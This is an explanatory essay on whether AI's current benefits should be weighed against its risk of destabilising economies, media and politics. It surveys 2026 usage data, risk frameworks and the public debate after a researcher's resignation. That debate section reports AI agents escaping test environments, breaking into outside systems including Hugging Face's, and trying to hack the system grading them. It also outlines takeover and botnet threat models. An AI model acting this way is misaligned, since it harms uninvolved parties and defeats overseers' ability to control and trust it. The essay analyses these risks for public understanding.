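# Whether the risk that AI destabilises economies, media and politics should be weighed against the present benefits of AI assistance

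## What is being compared

Generative artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. AI assistance is the help people get from today's AI systems, such as writing, coding, tutoring, research and advice. Researchers have warned that the same technology could damage labour markets, the supply of reliable information, and the working of elections and governments. Such damage amounts to destabilisation when it impairs a whole economy, media system or political system and is hard to repair.

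In the autumn of 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether, and how, to weigh the benefits of AI assistance against the risk that AI destabilises economies, media and politics. The two are hard to compare. AI already helps people in a great many small ways that they can describe, whereas the danger is a matter of probabilities, and much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

### AI assistance in late 2026

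OpenAI said at the start of December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that relays Bloomberg. Just over 100 million of them pay. The rest, about nine in ten, pay nothing, so OpenAI's revenue is a poor guide to what they gain. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it.

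Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, about one percentage point more than in the previous quarter. But use is uneven. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports rates of 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, a gap that is widening, and rates of 33.0% in the United States and 64.3% in Singapore.

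Estimates of how common AI is at work depend heavily on what pollsters ask. In a national survey reported by Nordqvist (2026) in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, 45.2% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. But it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours, and the survey's organisers estimate the time it saved at 2.2%. Weekly use is lower, at 28% of employees, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. Even so, the share of American adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

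OpenAI publishes statistics on a million ChatGPT messages a month, which a language model sorts by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures for September 2026. Practical guidance, meaning how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health and fitness, made up 28.1% of requests, and writing made up 21.4%. Requests about work made up 32.2%, down from 51.6% in July 2024. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6% over the same period. That fall may be partly an artefact, because the data exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's separate coding tool. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

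Two more figures bear on how much people rely on the answers. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about one in five of Americans' work requests to ChatGPT are for help with a decision, the most common kind. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal) reports that OpenAI now puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's but has not explained how it compared the two.

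Users describe the gains as real but fairly modest. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users polled by Gallup say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, adds that employees who use AI report gains in speed and creativity, and are more likely than others to have already had good jobs.

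### Three kinds of destabilisation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) illustrates the economic risk with a scenario set in 2040, whose figures are illustrative and not a forecast. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few of the expected new jobs appear, because AI systems also maintain and improve AI systems. Governments consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but companies resist the taxes that would fund it. Kasirzadeh also describes a faster danger in financial markets, where trading programs react rapidly to one another, so a fall in prices sets off selling that pushes prices down further.

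One voter's experience can illustrate the risk to media. Two days before an election, a recording appears in which a candidate takes a bribe. The candidate calls it a forgery. Newspapers cannot establish the truth in time, and the voter finds a dozen fluent articles, half of them on each side, but cannot tell which ones a journalist wrote. The voter may mistakenly believe a fake, but the larger loss comes when repeated episodes teach voters to disbelieve genuine recordings too, since a politician who really took a bribe can then dismiss the evidence. Kasirzadeh extends the worry to private life, where a message or call can convincingly imitate someone the recipient trusts.

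Governments have so far needed their citizens, who pay the taxes, staff the offices and fill the ranks of the police and army, and who can refuse. A general strike would do little harm to a state that drew most of its revenue from a handful of automated companies and used software for the work of its clerks, inspectors and police. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear. Some researchers expect this loss of citizens' power to happen slowly and call it gradual disempowerment. Surveillance could make the problem worse. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which a government watches its citizens more closely, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, until people censor themselves because someone might be watching.

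### How bad the harm is, and how it arrives

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of whole societies, whether or not anyone dies. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A depression that put a third of a continent out of work would be catastrophic, but countries have recovered from depressions. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be existential even if it killed no one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, also distinguishes the two by whether recovery is possible. It classes mass unemployment and the failure of democratic institutions under widespread disinformation as catastrophic, and a permanent totalitarian regime as existential. Destabilisation of economies, media or politics could therefore be either, depending on whether people can repair the damage.

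Researchers agree much less on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at harm to about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who asked 272 experts to rate AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set it far lower: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The financial threshold is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Anyone who quotes a "chance of catastrophe" from AI should therefore give the threshold used.

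Kasirzadeh also distinguishes risks by how the harm comes about. Decisive risk is risk from one sudden event, while accumulative risk is risk from many smaller harms that add up until a system fails. Writers on existential risk from AI have mostly pictured the decisive kind. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, speaks of "a single decisive event". In the standard illustration, popularised by Nick Bostrom, a machine far more capable than any human has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It eliminates people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material.

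Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect each other. It starts with local disturbances, such as a wave of redundancies in one industry or a run of forged recordings in one country. These spread through existing connections. For example, workers who lose their wages pay less tax and buy less, and one AI system takes another's false output as its input. Feedback amplifies the disturbances. Meanwhile, they wear down resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have survived pushes the weakened one past a threshold.

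In the 2040 story, the last shock is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids on three continents. Already unsteady markets collapse in the blackout. Years of manipulated media have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem trivial individually but not in total.

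The distinction matters for policy because the two routes call for different safeguards. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI development to guard against decisive risk, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements. Accumulative risk calls for many observers who each monitor one sector and share what they see, much as financial regulators look for strain across the banking system.

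Humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations, but Kasirzadeh argues that none of them was as tightly connected as ours, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a worldwide emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach everywhere, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which does not require permanent damage and fits the three pictures above better. Even on that reading, the 2040 story is a thought experiment that shows how a chain of causes could unfold without giving its probability. Kasirzadeh asks for simulations and historical data because nobody yet knows how the feedback loops would interact.

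### Present harm, future harm and present policy

Arguments about AI often conflate three questions: how much harm today's systems can do, how much harm later systems could do, and what to do now.

If clerks in a welfare office draft their letters with a chatbot, the letters may go out faster, with a clerk checking each one and nobody losing a job. That chatbot may well be harmless, but we can't judge from it whether a later system would be harmless if it read the application, decided the claim and handled the appeal with no clerk involved. To judge that system, we would need to know how quickly AI abilities are growing and how strong the bottlenecks are. Bottlenecks are things outside the AI model, such as laws, habits or slow organisations, that limit how fast its abilities change society. One example would be a rule that a human official must sign every decision. Grey and Segerie expect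 danger to rise with ability, because the advances that make a system better at programming may also make it better at deception and manipulation. They present their curve of this relationship as an illustration, and it is not based on measurements.

A view about later systems also doesn't settle what the office, or a parliament, should do this year. Suppose everyone agreed that full automation of such offices was ten years away. If a new unemployment insurance scheme would take eight years to legislate and build, the fact that the present chatbot is harmless would not be a reason to delay it. If the office could cancel the later system at a week's notice, it might lose nothing by waiting to decide until it knew more.

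Much therefore depends on irreversibility, which means that nobody can undo a use or a harm once it proves damaging. It also depends on how people find out about harms. An office that tries the automated system on a hundred claims is learning by using, which means finding out about harms by deploying the technology. Learning by waiting means finding out about them as time passes, for instance from researchers who study the system before the office buys it.

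The same confusion can also occur in reverse. Being certain that future systems will wreck the labour market is not in itself a reason to take the drafting tool away from the clerks.

Accumulative risk makes even present harm harder to assess. A chatbot may be harmless in any single office, while thousands of offices that rely on the same model all repeat its mistakes on the same day. On this view, one would have to look at all the uses of today's systems together before calling them harmless.

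### Possible answers

One option is to weigh the benefits against the risk. This requires the last of four meanings of "risk" that Kasirzadeh lists: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. For example, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice with an average liability of $500,000 gives an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. The benefits must then be expressed in the same unit. Weighing also invites a comparison between the extra benefit and the extra risk of one more step in AI development or use, rather than between total benefit and total risk. For example, when a government decides whether to permit a stronger model, its citizens can keep the present one either way.

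Another answer is to set a limit on risk that may not be exceeded whatever the benefits. Building codes work in roughly this way, since a block of flats must bear a certain load and the builder may not trade strength for lower rents. Below the limit, decisions can still be based on benefits as usual. Whoever sets the limit needs some idea of how probable the harm is, but need not put a price on the collapse of a democracy. Kasirzadeh finds both approaches in the history of regulation. American agencies from the 1960s to the 1980s relied on cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify. Precautionary rules are based on the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to withhold protection when the harm could be catastrophic. Kasirzadeh favours some mixture of the two.

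People who deny that the benefits and the risk conflict do so for different reasons. Some think the danger is too slight or too speculative to count. Others accept the danger but expect it to come from future systems, so people could keep using existing models for tutoring and letter-writing even if governments halted work on stronger ones. Still others expect AI to increase resilience, for example by helping newsrooms expose forged recordings, in which case more assistance would mean less risk. These are all factual claims, and one that is true of the labour market may not be true of the media or the state.

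## How large-scale harm is played down in public

### A resignation and its replies

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced about a week apart that models had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

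Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. As Stanciuc (2026) summarises the complaint in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that the safety work at both companies is genuine but inadequate to the pressure they are under. Coxon also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

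Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI now helps build the next generation of AI, which has made progress much faster since about the summer. The other was the incident at OpenAI, in which a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Training would continue throughout the process Amodei proposes. Independent evaluators would first work inside every leading AI company with the access of an employee, which Anthropic has promised to allow. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress,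 and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon much more than disagreeing. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft and Google's Demis Hassabis endorsed the call for a slower pace, according to Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026).

President Donald Trump called recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", as Global News reports in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop, and should give other companies the tools to defend themselves instead of asking for regulation. Columnists joined the criticism over the following weeks, and many shared Sharp's view in *Some of All Fears* (2026) that anxiety about AI is rational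 but the September debate was absurd and irresponsible.

Five arguments against alarm recur in these replies, and several commentators use more than one. They differ a good deal in quality.

### Whether today's systems are too weak

Hardly anyone in the dispute denied outright that AI could do large-scale harm. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) came closest in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, but only about machines that escape control. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose account Ball relays, OpenAI's engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had mistakenly left the model a route to the internet. She says they could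 have switched the model off at any time, had they been paying attention.

The argument that large-scale harm is not a present concern needs two premises. The first is that a system can do only as much harm as its abilities allow. The second is that today's systems have slight abilities, since their worst known escape needed human carelessness and injured nobody.

The premise about AI's abilities was easier to defend a few years ago. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes several tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026) reports that Vance says a robot takeover like Skynet's in the *Terminator* films is "not gonna happen", but calls hacking the most obvious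 harmful use of the leading models so far.

Mitchell's account of the break-in is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it isn't reassuring. If a disabled safeguard and a forgotten connection were enough, the same thing can happen wherever people are careless, and companies often are. The damage stayed small partly because the agents' abilities were limited. Amodei argues that a more capable group with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That would exceed the $100 billion at which Saeri and colleagues set their financial threshold for a catastrophe. Many people dispute the forecast, as Skai.gr's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026) notes, and it should be treated only as one well-placed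 person's worry, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on the date.

The best recent evidence of AI models' weakness comes from office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. An employer who replaced a team of analysts with an unsupervised model that month would probably have regretted it. Researchers who regard AI as a normal technology would add that slow organisations delay its effects even where models can do the work.

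But these results are a poor guide to other kinds of harm. Research requires judgement about what matters, whereas a hacker can make many attempts, needs only one to work, and can tell immediately when it does. Someone who floods an election campaign with forged articles doesn't need them to be good either.

In *So, what's the beef with AI?*, the writer Carlos Orsi (2026) lists four ways in which ordinary AI can be dangerous. It may take an illegal or unsafe shortcut because the shortcut is efficient. It may produce work that looks right but contains mistakes that people notice late or never. It can make incompetent criminals more capable. It can also remove the effort that used to deter people from doing harm. Forty years ago, threatening a stranger meant writing a letter, buying a stamp and worrying about being traced. Today it takes less than a minute online, and threats have multiplied.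 All of these dangers except the unsafe shortcut work through lazy, hurried or malicious people, so they don't require more intelligent AI.

The weakness of present AI systems is a reason not to expect employers to replace skilled staff wholesale for now. It is not as reassuring about hacking or forgery, because people who intend harm can use the software to do the work. Nor does it show what later systems will do.

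### Extinction as a distraction

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks people should worry about the apocalypse, but he complains in an interview that they can talk about nothing else (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He would like governments to encourage companies to use AI to help their workers rather than replace them. He would also like schools to deal with a technology that is damaging them but could become a tutor for everyone. Those choices are open now, and he thinks too few people are discussing them.

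In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) angrily accuses the press of missing the deadlier fact that the agencies meant to protect the public no longer function. Ball wants urgent legislation against fraud, the generation of child abuse images, breaches of artists' copyright and the use of deepfakes (forged recordings or pictures of real people) to subvert democracy. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist, who thinks that talk of extinction may obscure such dangers, intentionally or not.

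Harm can also be played down more subtly, by obscuring who is to blame. Ball objects that reporters who write that a model has "gone rogue" describe a company's security failure as though the model had committed a crime. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) extends this objection to the vocabulary of AI in general. A chatbot predicts likely text in the same way whether the result is true or false, but saying that it "hallucinates" when it invents a court case suggests that it normally perceives the truth and has briefly stopped doing so. A legislator misled by the word may wait for the fault to clear up, even though the unreliability is part of how the product works.

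The basic argument assumes that attention is scarce and that discussion of extinction uses it up, so nearer harms get less of it. The last step looks doubtful for the general public. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll, dated the day after Coxon's resignation, in which 80% of respondents expected AI to eliminate a large number of jobs over the next five to ten years, and 64% thought it would probably endanger the human race one day. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions, so the exact figures deserve caution, but fear of extinction had plainly not driven out fear for jobs. In an experiment, reading about extinction also did not make people care less about present harms.

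Legislatures are a harder case because a committee has only so many days for hearings, and a measure designed for one danger may be useless against another. The evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies would check how the companies train and test their models, but they would not help a clerk who has lost a job. Mollick and Ball are right that somebody must also work on the clerk's problem, and a parliament that spent its whole term on superintelligence would neglect it.

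None of this is a reason to worry less about economies, media or politics. Comparing the views of people who make the argument shows that most make it because they are worried about these things.

| Commentator | On extinction | Other harms they fear |
|---|---|---|
| Mollick, in Mills | Worth worrying about | Lost jobs, damaged schools |
| Ball | A fantasy | Fraud, deepfakes that subvert democracy |
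| Franzen | Not a worry | People using AI to oppress, hurt and kill |
| Orsi | Quite unlikely | Unnoticed errors, better-equipped criminals |
| Vance, in IANS | Killer robots will not happen | Hacking, careless product design |

Another example is a column by Reed Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor. Its headline, *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, sounds like a general dismissal, but its summary line warns that people who blindly believe the talk of extinction could end up "missing some real risks, like economic or societal destabilization". Readers who see only the headline will come away with nearly the opposite message.

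Franzen's reasons show that a case against extinction risk may have little to do with destabilisation. Franzen believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did attack, people would have other powerful AI systems to defend them. The first belief is shaky, since a machine can be very good at reaching a goal that is not kind, as in the story of the paperclips. But even if Franzen is right, a government could use obedient AI to watch and punish its critics, a danger Franzen goes on to name. That needs no hostile machine, and an AI that valued humanity would be no protection if it still did as it was told.

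Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* starts from the same doubts about extinction but reaches a much more radical conclusion. It argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it ends in extinction, and asks why private companies have such power over the future at all.

### The motives of those who warn

In *The death of humanity*, Stephen Messer (2026) writes that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because the danger makes them important. Messer co-founded Collective[i], which sells AI software for forecasting sales.

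Others suspect that warnings about AI have a commercial motive. The warnings may serve as advertising, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Regulation may also suit large companies, which can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. Vance told reporters that it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse" when AI companies begged the government to regulate them (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

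The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar case in the *New York Times* in December 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: The 'AI Fear Arbitrage'*, her case centres on a Monday when a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption that protects much of online banking. People advised each other to fill water jugs and print their documents. That morning Amodei called for more regulation and Anthropic's stock jumped. Anthropic did not comment on the rumour until that evening, when it published the research. The feared disaster had not happened. Parekh presents both sides and leans against the charge.

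This counts against the warnings themselves only if the people who warn gain from being believed and that gain makes the warnings likely to be false. Their gains are less clear than they look. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was preparing to go public, left the industry, and denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". Amodei's company may well profit from regulation, but Vance, who is not an ally of his, told a podcast that everybody who knows Amodei describes him as sincere and not trying to capture the regulators. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger also acted in good faith. Investors have not consistently rewarded alarm either. In September, the news outlet that published Sunil's article ran a headline saying that AI stocks fell after chief executives united behind a slowdown.

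Even a proven motive would only make someone's word less reliable. It wouldn't affect whether agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, which investigators can establish from the machines' records. Messer uses a better rule when it helps the argument, which is that people are more believable when they say something against their own interests. Two of Anthropic's economists reported in March 2026 finding no overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, and Messer says this deserves notice because it comes from a company that sells a frightening future. But the same rule also makes Hubinger more believable, because Hubinger's employer is unlikely to have liked hearing that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence. It should also make readers a little wary of an AI entrepreneur who tells them that AI is safe.

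Suspicion is more useful when it leads people to ask for evidence. Ball complains that nobody seems curious about how Hubinger arrived at 10%. The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot check or correct a number that comes from inside a company without the reasoning behind it. Independent evaluators would help if they could publish their findings. It is also reasonable to be suspicious of the details of any law that a company recommends, since a sincere person can still prefer rules that happen to favour the firm.

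The charge of self-interest is weaker against those who warn of destabilisation. Mollick teaches at a university and Ball and Orsi are writers, so none of them depends on an AI company for a salary. Mollick did have a new book on AI to promote, but disqualifying everyone with a book would leave few people to listen to.

### The size of the benefits

The economist Michael Strain made this argument from history in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. In 1800, 43% of children died before the age of five, and by 2017 only 4% did. Strain credits technological progress, which brought medicines, more food, electricity and higher wages, and he expects AI to improve human welfare as earlier general-purpose technologies did. He argues that new jobs will replace those that disappear. Most people now work in occupations that did not exist before 1940, and no economist of the early nineteenth century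 could have predicted the job of circuit layout designer. He also expects forged videos to create demand for tools that authenticate genuine ones. He adds that AI tutors may strengthen democracy by educating citizens, and that an AI-designed drug might stop a pandemic.

In *Who's Afraid of AI?*, Dawson (2026) likewise answers Coxon by citing the benefits that new technology can bring to everyone. Messer goes further and promises "the most magical stretch of history" that any generation has lived through, "if we do not screw it up", which is the same condition that people who warn about AI have in mind.

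The two sides also agree about the size of the benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The two sides disagree about whether going somewhat slower would do more harm than it would prevent.

History is a weak guide to how much good AI will do. Child deaths fell over two centuries, and not because of inventions alone. Clean water and vaccines reached most children because governments laid pipes and ran clinics. If AI is to do as much good, somebody will have to approve new drugs, pay for them and persuade people to take them, and an unstable society does all of this badly. Damage to institutions would therefore reduce the benefits of AI as well as add to the harm, so it is a mistake to treat the two as independent.

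An average over two hundred years also doesn't show what happened to particular people. Strain accepts this, and in the same column predicts economic turmoil that will be painful for many workers and warns that media and politicians may need time to learn how to expose deepfakes. He calls for more help for displaced workers, a stronger safety net in some countries and appropriate regulation. People who cite his argument as a reason to do nothing leave out this part, which is the last third of the column.

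A marginal comparison, which looks only at the next step, is more relevant. Child mortality in 1800 shows what people would lose without any modern technology, which nobody is proposing to give up. Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training new models, but more slowly, and society would get better systems a year or two later. That delay is a serious loss, as anyone waiting for a treatment knows, and advocates of a slower pace should acknowledge this more often. In return, Amodei expects a much lower chance that something goes badly wrong. Whether the exchange is a good one depends on how much risk the extra time would remove, and the benefits of past technology have no bearing on that.

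The argument from AI's present benefits succeeds against proposals to abolish AI or stop developing it, but it barely addresses the case for releasing the next model a year later and better tested.

### Alarms that came to nothing

The editorial board of the American site Issues & Insights responded to Coxon's warning by listing earlier predictions that failed. In *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), it cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1970 prediction that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the following decade. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter warned that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s, but American reserves have since grown by 28%. After so many predictions of doom from experts, the board sees no reason to be concerned about another.

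Messer tells a similar story about AI alone, but gets the chronology wrong. On this account, the alarm from about 2013 to 2023 was that radiologists, lorry drivers and translators would lose their jobs, yet radiologists are now overwhelmed with work and American unemployment has stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% since the start of 2025. Messer says that when the predictions about jobs failed, the same people switched to warning of extinction. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2014, and Strain was already answering predictions of extinction in 2023, before the supposed switch. Nor have the same people simply replaced one warning with another. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too limited to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

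Orsi jokes that people who dismiss predictions of doomsday because earlier ones failed will be wrong only once, with nobody left to point out the mistake. The underlying point about evidence is sound. Anyone looking back at past warnings of extinction must have survived, so they will find that every warning failed, however dangerous the world has been. They cannot tell from that record alone whether they were safe or lucky.

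Orsi's answer shows that a record of survival is poor evidence of safety, but anyone who predicts disaster still has to explain how it would come about. By itself, the answer could be used to defend any prediction of disaster, however implausible. Orsi doesn't use it that way, and thinks extinction by AI quite unlikely.

It also applies only to extinction, since people would survive an economic collapse and could record it. For disasters that people survive, the record of warnings is mixed. Epidemiologists had warned for years of a pandemic like COVID-19 before it came. Other warnings led people to prevent the disaster, as when governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A list of only mistaken alarms leaves out both kinds of case. Vance has compared the excitement about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, with governments' reaction to COVID-19,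 according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). That is a weak example for anyone who thinks that alarms are usually false, because the pandemic was a real danger, though it might show that governments can respond badly to one.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) uses forecasters' track records to argue for alarm rather than against it. Bregman writes that for ten years reasonable-sounding critics repeatedly and wrongly predicted that AI would stop improving, while a small group with outlandish expectations kept being right. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who forecasts that progress is about to stop. But most of the group's successes concerned what AI would be able to do, and a person can foresee a technology's abilities very well and still misjudge what a society will do with it.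 Ehrlich correctly predicted that the world's population would go on growing quickly, but misjudged how farmers and governments would respond.

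## Whether gains and catastrophe can be put on one scale

Weighing AI assistance against destabilisation means comparing hours saved on letters and lesson plans with the chance that a labour market or an electoral system stops working. Economists convert such different things into one unit by estimating what people would pay to get each good or avoid each harm. Applied to AI, this method gives answers that range from switching the technology off immediately to tolerating a one-in-three chance of extinction. The assumptions behind these answers matter more than the answers, and some critics reject the method in principle.

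### What the next step adds

One objection to simple weighing is that people would keep today's AI assistance even if a government blocked the next model, so the only fair comparison is between the benefits and risks that the next model would add. Those added benefits could be small even if the total benefit of AI assistance is enormous, or they could exceed the benefits of all earlier models combined.

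This objection is right in principle, but keeping today's AI is hard to separate from developing it further. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and the investors who cover the cost presumably expect to earn it back from better products, so free access might shrink if development stopped. Forgers and hackers would still have today's models, and newer models might help their victims. A fair comparison has to include these effects, most of which are hard to estimate.

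### Who gains, who loses and who agreed

A translator in Lisbon may lose most of her income to software that gives a student in Nairobi free lessons. If the student and millions like him gain more than the translator and her colleagues lose, the total is positive, but she never agreed to the exchange and gets nothing from it.

Economists usually reply that when the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. That helps the translator only if somebody pays her. Portugal can tax local firms that save money on translation, but it is much less able to tax an American company that makes most of the profit. Some losses, such as the loss of an election people could trust, also have no obvious price, and money can't reverse them.

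Consent is a more demanding standard than compensation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, because any one person could then block it. Governments often impose risks on people who object, for instance by opening a motorway where some drivers will certainly die.

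Refusing also harms some people who never agreed to it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain and less to lose from powerful AI arriving early than people who are already comfortable. A cautious policy may therefore suit comfortable people, who are also the most likely to write it. Distribution and consent don't determine whether to go faster or slower, but they are good reasons to show who gets each gain and who bears each loss, and to leave the decision to someone the losers can vote out.

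### Unknown probabilities and the worst case

Weighing AI's benefits against a possible catastrophe requires probabilities, and there may be no useful ones for AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has written about this problem for two decades, argued in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. One of his reasons was that politicians put off measures with immediate costs and distant benefits.

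Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers this question for AI, among other subjects. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put probabilities on outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anybody has a basis for answering.

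The maximin rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, a person who chooses option A either gets $100 or is shot, a person who chooses option B gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Most people would choose B. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule makes sense when three conditions all hold: nobody can estimate the probabilities, the chooser cares little about what the riskier option might add, and people could hardly accept that option's worst outcome. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible.

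For AI, the hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In one of his examples, a technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which seems foolish if the country can easily absorb the loss. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would give up by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities.

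Banning AI would sacrifice large benefits, so it fails Rawls's condition that caution should require giving up little. Delaying one new model by a year would give up much less, so the precautionary case for a delay is stronger than the case for a ban.

Some critics think that precautionary rules are incoherent. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that such rules, when stated exactly, conflict with other reasonable principles of choice. Suppose that two policies each carry a 1% chance of collapse. The first has a 60% chance of bringing prosperity and a 39% chance of stagnation, and the second reverses those figures. A rule based only on the chance of catastrophe treats both policies as acceptable, although everybody should prefer the first. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends the proof to cases where people cannot compare every probability or every value. Defenders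 of precaution had suggested that this limit on comparison would avoid the conflict.

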